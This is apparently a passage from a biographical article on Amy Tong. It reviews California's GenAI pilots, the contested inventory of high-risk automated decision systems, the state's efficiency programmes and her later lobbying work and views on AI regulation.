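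The California Governor's Office announced the three contracts in *Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies to improve efficiency in state government* (2025), two months after Tong left the agency. It is unclear what became of the other two projects. The translation pilot included human review and editing from the start, according to the State of California's *Language access project*.

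The tax call centre is the only pilot with a published measure of its benefit. CDTFA's staff answered more than 660,000 calls in 2022–23, and the answers could be anywhere in over 16,000 pages of reference material. The tool transcribes a call, removes personal information, identifies the question, searches the material and drafts a reply, which the agent checks before using. This check makes the tool safer than the New York City chatbot Nguyễn mentioned, which gave false advice directly to business owners.

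The gain so far is small. An initial analysis found that the tool saved 1.5% of agents' time on calls, according to *In California, an AI Assistant Is Helping Collect Taxes*, a Sacramento Bee article reprinted in Government Technology. CDTFA estimated that this would let it answer over 10,000 more calls a year, which Thor Dunn, who runs the centre, considered a major improvement. But the centre has 120 agents, so the saving equals the work of fewer than two people. The one-year contract cost $445,000. CDTFA also hopes to stop moving 280 employees from other work to the phones at peak times, when calls rise by more than half. A 1.5% saving would be far too small for that. Only about a quarter of the agents had started using the tool, so the figure may improve.

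The two Caltrans contracts cost about $3.5 million in total. Newsom's office credited the tools with finding dangerous locations and patterns in crash data, but gave no figures on accuracy or on crashes prevented.

Human review is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. CalMatters, a non-profit news site, questioned how call centre staff would know when to trust the answers. The state's 2023 report had warned of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Agents who check every answer thoroughly save little time, and those under pressure to finish calls may not check properly. A useful evaluation would therefore measure how often agents catch wrong answers as well as how quickly they work. CDTFA's announcement, *California Moving Forward with Generative Artificial Intelligence in State Call Center* (2025), covers only speed.

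Anica Walls, president of SEIU Local 1000, the union that represents CDTFA's employees, complained that the state had involved workers too late. Roy Kennedy, a GovOps spokesman, replied that the agency had engaged unions from the start and had met them more than a dozen times about the executive order. Walls responded that managers "probably do think an invitation is enough". She gave no specific examples, and her union had joined the governor's announcement five months earlier. Both accounts could be true, because the state could have held a dozen meetings about the order without letting call centre workers shape the tool.

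A second round of projects began before Tong left. More than 30 technology companies presented ideas at a showcase in September 2024, and that December the state opened formal bidding for projects on housing, the budget and jobs, according to the State of California's *California advances GenAI projects to streamline state work* (2024).

### The inventory that found no high-risk systems

A separate law, Assembly Bill 302 of 2023, required CDT to list every "high-risk automated decision system" in state government. The term covers software that assists or replaces human judgment in decisions that seriously affect people, such as those about jobs, health care or criminal justice. The term also covers much older and simpler technology than GenAI.

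The California Department of Technology asked 204 state bodies about high-risk automated decision systems. None of the 198 that answered reported one, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

The finding that the state had no such systems was hard to believe. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the corrections department used the COMPAS program to score prisoners' risk of reoffending. The Employment Development Department had used a Thomson Reuters tool to score unemployment claims for fraud and paused benefits for 1.1 million people over the 2020 holidays. A state analysis later found that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley law and technology scholar who had worked on AI policy for the Biden administration, called the finding surprising. Legislative staff had also estimated that assessing similar systems would cost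 the state hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which makes little sense if the state had none.

Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, replied that CDT relied on departments to report accurately and left it to them to interpret the law. He said CDT did not know whether or how departments used the systems they had contracts for.

The next inventory undermined that defence. In June 2026, CDT's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six high-risk systems in use, including COMPAS and the Thomson Reuters tool. CDT attributed the change to closer checking, including meetings with the departments, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). Some of the systems had been in use for years, so CDT could have found them the first time by asking follow-up questions. Instead it had sent weekly reminders to return the forms.

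The departments were responsible for their wrong answers, and CDT for accepting them. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the law made CDT responsible for the inventory, and CDT's director reports directly to the governor on technology. Tong's responsibility was indirect. She was secretary when CDT collected the answers in August 2024, and CDT was part of her agency, but the corrections and employment departments were outside it. The published report is dated January 2025 but names her successor as secretary, so CDT must have finished or revised it after she left.

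The episode still bears on her GenAI programme, because the 2023 risk report used the same legal definition to decide which GenAI systems needed extra precautions. If departments could read that definition narrowly enough to exclude a tool for predicting reoffending, they could also exclude GenAI systems. Outsiders cannot check whether they did, because CDT refused to give CalMatters the GenAI inventory that Newsom's order required. Vitaliy Panych, the state's chief information security officer, said releasing it would create an unnecessary security risk. That may justify withholding technical details, but it is a poor reason to withhold a list of what the systems are used for.

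### Handover to Nick Maduros

On 28 February 2025 Newsom appointed Nick Maduros as secretary (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom appoints new Government Operations Secretary*, 2025). Maduros had directed CDTFA since 2017 and overseen its part in the call centre pilot. Tong stayed in the administration as a senior counselor to the governor.

The state has since moved from single-purpose pilots to general assistants for its staff. In September 2025 CDT launched Poppy, an assistant that helps employees draft documents and research policy. Sixty-seven departments gave input before a statewide rollout planned for July 2026. On 29 June 2026 Newsom announced an agreement with Anthropic that offers Claude to state agencies and local governments at half price, with free training (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership*, 2026).

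## Governor's adviser, lobbyist and public voice on AI, 2025 to 2026

Tong's new post, senior counselor to the governor, was an advisory job in Newsom's office. *Member Briefing Alert*, an article in the state technology trade publication Industry Insider — California, dates the appointment to March 2025, while California State University's profile of her gives April. Both could be right. In *Tong on New Senior Counselor Role*, a March interview with the same publication, she already used the title, but she described her departure from GovOps as still under way and said she would work on efficiency once she had the time.

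Her brief was government efficiency, technology and innovation, plus help with the recovery from the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. She no longer ran a department. She could advise Newsom and his secretaries and directors but not give them orders, so it is hard to trace results to her. For example, it is unclear what she did on the fire recovery.

Tong told Industry Insider — California that the state's shortage of money was a main reason Newsom wanted her to work on efficiency full time. She aimed to deliver services with less internal work and, where technology allowed, in a different way, rather than drop them to balance the budget.

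### The comparison with DOGE and the July 2025 order

The interviewer asked Tong whether she was forming a California version of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration had set up that January to cut federal spending and staff. Tong called the question fair but said she did not even bring up the name. She said Newsom had championed efficiency since taking office six years earlier, so California was not reacting to Washington.

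The history mostly supports her. The California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-30-25* (2025), which Newsom signed on 15 July, lists efficiency projects going back to his first week in office in 2019. The comparison with DOGE persisted anyway. The Sun Reporter ran the headline *Gov. Newsom Announces California's Version of DOGE But Better*, and in June 2026 Newsom contrasted his own approach with "blindly slashing programs", apparently referring to DOGE.

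The order gave every agency 90 days to submit at least one free or cheap idea for saving effort, but it set no target for cutting staff or spending. Newsom gave GovOps a month to report on ways to speed up hiring, purchasing and contracts. He also told CDT to look for ways to simplify the approval of IT projects. Tong had run CDT for the first five years of the existing process, so her work on efficiency included a problem she had helped create. CDT had since built a newer process for GenAI projects, and Newsom suggested extending it to other projects.

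On the same day, Newsom announced a task force of technology executives, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom advances government effectiveness and efficiency with new executive order* (2025). The wider effort became known as the California Breakthrough Project.

Ballard Partners (2026), the lobbying firm where Tong now works, says she "spearheaded" the order. Her name does not appear in it, and Newsom gave the tasks to GovOps, ODI and other departments. But efficiency was her assignment, so she probably played some part in preparing the order. The claim is plausible, though the firm has an interest in her reputation.

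### The programmes she promoted

On 22 September 2025, Tong briefed technology companies and other subscribers at a Sacramento hotel. The event notice, Industry Insider — California's *California Member Briefing with Amy Tong, Senior Counselor to the Governor* (2025), lists her main topics as the Request for Innovative Ideas, the Innovation Fellows and Engaged California.

**Request for Innovative Ideas (RFI2).** In ordinary purchasing, a department decides what solution it wants, vendors quote a price, and officials compare written proposals. With RFI2, the state describes a problem and leaves the solution to the vendors. *Challenge-Based Procurement for Technology Acquisition*, a presentation on the Oregon Legislature's website, divides this kind of purchase into three phases:

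1. **Vetting:** officials check that bidders understand the problem and are ready to do business in the state.
2. **Demonstrating:** bidders show that their solution works, usually with a small trial version.
3. **Negotiating:** the state and the chosen bidder agree on terms.

Newsom created RFI2 in 2019. It was first used for wildfire and produced monitoring cameras that were working in time for the 2020 fire season. As in the GenAI pilots, officials see a product work before they buy it. Vendors also have to do more work before they know whether they will get a contract, which probably favours companies that can bear the risk.

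Tong thought it too restrictive to hear from companies only through a formal procurement. She wanted more demonstration days, at which companies would respond to a short "challenge statement" and talk with officials before the state decided what to buy. The state had already held such a day for GenAI in 2024, while she was secretary. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *Innovation Showcase* now works in much the same way. Companies can submit an idea at any time, and GovOps and the office choose some of them to present to state teams. The showcase lets officials learn what exists with little effort, but it does not shorten the procurement that follows. Tong said vendors had complained to her about how long procurement takes, and she promised to work on it.

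ODI started the Innovation Fellows programme in August 2025 with 21 state employees from 15 departments, nominated by their agency secretaries and department directors. After a week of training, the fellows spent 80% of their time for six months on problems in state services. Their projects included finding out how to simplify college students' access to food benefits and planning a single website for state grants.

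The California Office of Data and Innovation's *California Breakthrough milestone* reports 17,000 hours of work on 25 projects. That figure is credible, since 21 people working four days a week for six months would work about that many hours, but it measures effort rather than results. Most of the listed projects were still in research or planning when the first group of fellows graduated. Anne Crew-Renzo, who runs the office's innovation training, said that nobody had really expected to solve such problems in six months. Ballard Partners' description of Tong's overhaul as "successfully deploying" modernisation projects by the end of 2025 therefore seems too strong, at least for the fellows' work.

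The programme continued after Tong left. Another senior counselor, Vivek Viswanathan, guides its third group, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *Next group of Governor's Innovation Fellows begins transformational journey*.

**Engaged California** is an online platform for public consultation that the state modelled on similar efforts in Taiwan. Participants give their views and then discuss them to find proposals that most of them can support. Newsom launched it in February 2025 with a consultation on recovery from the Los Angeles fires, which led to 19 recommendations. In a second pilot, the state asked its employees how to make government more efficient. More than 1,450 took part and offered over 2,500 ideas.

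*Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, from the California Governor's Office, treats the ratio of ideas to participants as a sign that people contribute when they feel heard. The ratio is weak evidence, because the employees had volunteered to give ideas and averaged fewer than two each. The number of ideas the state adopted would be a better measure.

The first consultation open to every resident, on AI and work, began on 7 May 2026, more than three months after Tong had left state government. The questionnaire closed on 2 July and small discussion groups followed, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that more than 2,700 people took part, which is fewer than one in 10,000 Californians. People who sign up for a consultation on AI are also likely to have stronger views than those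 who don't. The state planned to correct for this by choosing discussion groups that reflected the workforce. The consultation can still reveal problems and proposals that officials had missed, but the number of participants who favoured a policy is a poor measure of its support across the state.

The best evidence of what the efficiency work achieved comes from the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom convenes tech industry leaders to advance government efficiency and effectiveness* (2026). It credits the Breakthrough group with these results, among others:

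- $12 million saved by combining eight departments' technology contracts into one
- more than $563,000 saved on printing in the prison system
- 67 general job titles merged to simplify hiring
- a GenAI tool that helped staff process over 1,200 public comments on a recycling rule about 30% faster

These results are useful but modest. The two savings with dollar figures come to less than 1% of the planned cost of the child welfare system alone. The governor's office was also reporting on its own programme and did not say which results dated from Tong's time as adviser.

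### Leaving the state

Tong's last day was 31 January 2026. StateScoop reported that she wrote on LinkedIn that leaving was a difficult decision but the right one for her, and that she was taking a break with her family, not retiring.

On 27 February Newsom appointed her to the Racial Equity Commission, a state advisory body. The post is unpaid and does not need Senate confirmation. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces appointments 2.27.2026* (2026) describes her as senior counselor "since 2025", which implies she still held the job, but the wording is probably out of date. It also lists her as registered to vote without a party preference.

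### Ballard Partners

On 1 June 2026 Tong joined Ballard Partners as a partner in its Sacramento office and head of its new Emerging Technology and AI Practice Group. It was her first job in the private sector. She told Industry Insider — California that she would stay on the Racial Equity Commission (*Former State CIO Tong to Join Ballard Partners, Run AI Practice*).

Ballard Partners lobbies governments for its clients and advises them on policy. Its Washington clients include Amazon, TikTok, Netflix and United Airlines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ballard Partners Links With Australian Firm TG Public Affairs* (2026). It is unclear which clients Tong works for. StateScoop's *Former California technology leader Amy Tong to lead new AI working group* mentions government clients, but also reports the firm's statement that organisations, which would include companies, want advice on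 AI rules, procurement and dealing with government.

The firm earned more from federal lobbying in 2025 than any other. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026) put the total at more than $88 million and linked the growth to the firm's ties to the Trump administration. *Trump 2.0 Shakes Up K Street Power Balance*, from the Washington news site NOTUS, put it at $87.6 million, up from $19.3 million in 2024. NOTUS called the firm's founder, Brian Ballard, a Trump ally and listed Susie Wiles and Pam Bondi, then the White House chief of staff and the attorney general, among its former staff. Ballard describes the firm as "fiercely bipartisan" and says he is building it to last beyond this administration.

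### Her views on AI

Tong has made few detailed public statements about AI policy. The clearest come from the March 2025 interview, when she was still a state official, and from her conversation with StateScoop about joining Ballard Partners.

In the earlier interview she defended CDT's rules on GenAI in state contracts, which some vendors saw as one more thing to report. Tong argued that companies that disclose their use of GenAI early face less scrutiny later, particularly over privacy, which worried the Legislature. She added that the state should change the process if it proved too laborious. Her position is reasonable for a buyer, because a department that finds out about an AI feature after signing a contract has less room to negotiate and may already have put residents' data into the system. She offered no figures on whether early disclosure saves time overall, though the state could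 measure this.

By June 2026 she was talking about AI policy more broadly. She wanted to "curb the development of AI, but not so much that we stifle the innovation". She also wanted people to pay more attention to how they apply AI and less to how companies develop it.

These two ideas are hard to combine. Rules on use can stop a department from letting a chatbot decide who gets benefits, but curbing the development of more powerful models would require rules for the companies that build them. Tong may have used "development" loosely to mean the spread of AI in general. In that case her position is consistent and close to what she did in government, where she left the technology to the companies and set conditions on how the state bought and used it. But she also told StateScoop that she was proud of California and other states' work to regulate AI, and California's laws cover the development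 of the most advanced models as well as their use.

She also hoped to help persuade federal officials to adopt national rules, so that companies would not face a different set in each state. She thought California had done what was needed while there was no federal regulation.

The main argument for national rules is that following many different ones is expensive and confusing. IAPP's *Regulatory Crossroads* (2026), a conference session from an association of privacy professionals, describes companies as facing "fragmented, overlapping or unclear rules". A company that sells the same product in every state would find it easier to design and test it against a single standard, and small companies would gain most because they have fewer lawyers. However, a national AI law would solve only part of the problem, because banks and health care companies would still have to reconcile it with the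 rules of their own industries.

Eleven days before Tong joined Ballard Partners, Newsom signed an order on AI and the workforce that provides the basis for an objection, though he was not responding to her. In it, he argued that California's laws on advanced AI, children's safety, privacy and consumer protection prove that innovation and growth are "fully compatible with common sense guardrails" (California Governor's Office (2026)). If he is right, state rules harm the industry less than supporters of a single standard fear, and replacing them with a weaker federal law would give up protections for little benefit.

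"Proving" is too strong a word. Newsom's office counted 32 of the top 50 AI companies as based in California in July 2025 and 33 in May 2026, so the laws have not driven them away. But a company can't escape a state's rules on what it sells there by moving its headquarters, so these counts are weak evidence of what the rules cost. They also don't measure the cost of 50 different sets of rules, which was Tong's concern.

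The disagreement depends largely on whether a federal law would replace state laws or set a minimum that states could exceed. With a minimum, California would keep its protections, but companies would still face different rules in different states. Companies would get the single standard if the federal law replaced state laws, but the strength of that standard would then matter much more. Tong did not tell StateScoop which she preferred, and that interview appears to be her latest published statement on AI policy.
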